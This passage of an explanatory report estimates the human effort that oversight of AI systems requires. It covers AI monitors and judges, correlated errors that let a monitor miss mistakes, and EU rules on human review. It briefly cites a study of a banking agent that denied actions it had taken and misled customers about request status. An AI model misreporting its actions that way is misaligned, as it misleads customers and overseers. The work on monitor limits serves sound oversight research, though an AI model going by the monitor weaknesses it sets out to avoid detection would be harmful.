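| Setting what counts as an error | Accountability | Choose the rules and settle disputes |
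| Labelling cases that test the monitor | Evidence | Supply answers that don't depend on similar models |
| Deciding on serious consequences | Evidence and accountability | Confirm decisions or hear appeals |
| Answering for decisions | Accountability | Explain mistakes and put them right |

#### Sorting flags

AI already does most of the sorting, and it could probably do more. At the example service, people review 29 cases a day after two automated checks. Handing all of these to an AI reviewer would save about 3 hours of human work a day if each case takes six minutes, or 14 hours if each takes half an hour. People would still spend the 70 hours a day that the earlier staffing estimate gave for audits, incident work and upkeep.

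The operator would also have to prove that the AI reviewer was good enough. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 300 dismissed cases and find no real errors to show that the error rate among them was below 1%. The service has only about 20 false alarms a day, so people would have to read every dismissed case for 15 days, and repeat much of this work whenever the model changed.

#### Setting what counts as an error

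*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) shows how much AI judges depend on clear definitions. Two AI judges and a person read what a banking agent had told customers. The judges' agreement with the person was 0.81 and 0.92 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) on whether the agent had denied an action it had taken, but at most 0.09 on whether a message was misleading about the status of a request. Only one person did the check, so the category itself may have been unclear.

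A model can draft a definition of "misleading" and point out cases the definition doesn't cover. But a stricter definition protects customers better and causes more false alarms, and greater capability doesn't give a model the authority to make that trade-off for a bank. This work takes experienced people, but their hours depend on how often rules change and how many disputes arise, so they needn't grow in proportion to traffic.

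#### Labelling test cases

If the same kind of model labels the test cases and runs the monitor, errors that both make will count as correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no human labels. An operator could ask two models separately whether "the user authorised this deletion" and "the user did not authorise this deletion" are true. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same error.

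But if both models wrongly accept the first statement and reject the second, their answers look like correct ones. The researchers prove that without labels, this check gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors. In their tests on models' written answers, the check found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

AI labels can still reduce the work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, AI labels can at most halve the number of true labels needed, so an operator that would otherwise need 1,000 would still need at least 500. People don't have to produce all of these by reading cases, because planted errors and some program tests have known answers. But people are still needed for judgement calls and for kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

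#### Serious consequences and responsibility

Software can block a dangerous action faster than any person, but decisions to ban a customer or report someone to the police need human review. A mistake can do lasting harm to someone who may not know what evidence the software used. An appeal gives little protection if another model that tends to miss the same things decides it. A person who can ask for new information is more likely to notice that the original record was incomplete.

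Responsibility for the outcome would remain with people even if AI reviewers made no more mistakes than experts. A model can write an explanation, but the company has to pay any compensation, and its managers can lose their jobs. They need enough time to understand decisions made in their name, though they don't have to read every case.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of this requirement to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many ordinary chatbots and coding agents fall outside these categories.

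The article's detailed wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. It sets no general number of staff, cases or minutes, but for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each needed five minutes, every match would take ten minutes of human work. Some police and border uses are exempt from this two-person rule.

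Making reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since a reviewer who knows about it may still have only 30 seconds for each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, except most small companies, to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The law doesn't specify how long a person must spend on each complaint. The earlier estimate that EU users' appeals would occupy about 750 people assumed one minute per appeal. Checking only one complaint in 20 would take fewer than 40 people, but it is doubtful whether that would satisfy the ban on purely automated decisions. The duty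 doesn't clearly cover a chatbot whose conversations are private, because the law defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public.

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company may not normally use automated means alone to make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, such as refusing a loan. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

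The amount of work therefore depends on which rule applies. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loans a month and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take 5,000 hours a month. If the bank could automate the decisions and review only when a refused applicant asked for a human review, far fewer hours might be needed. At a request rate of 3.5%, about the share that appealed against Anthropic's account bans, the reviews would take 175 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job.

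European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, so routine approval doesn't count as human involvement. But neither they nor the law sets a minimum time per case. A bank that wanted to show its reviews were real could plant some wrong refusals among the cases and record how many its staff overturned.
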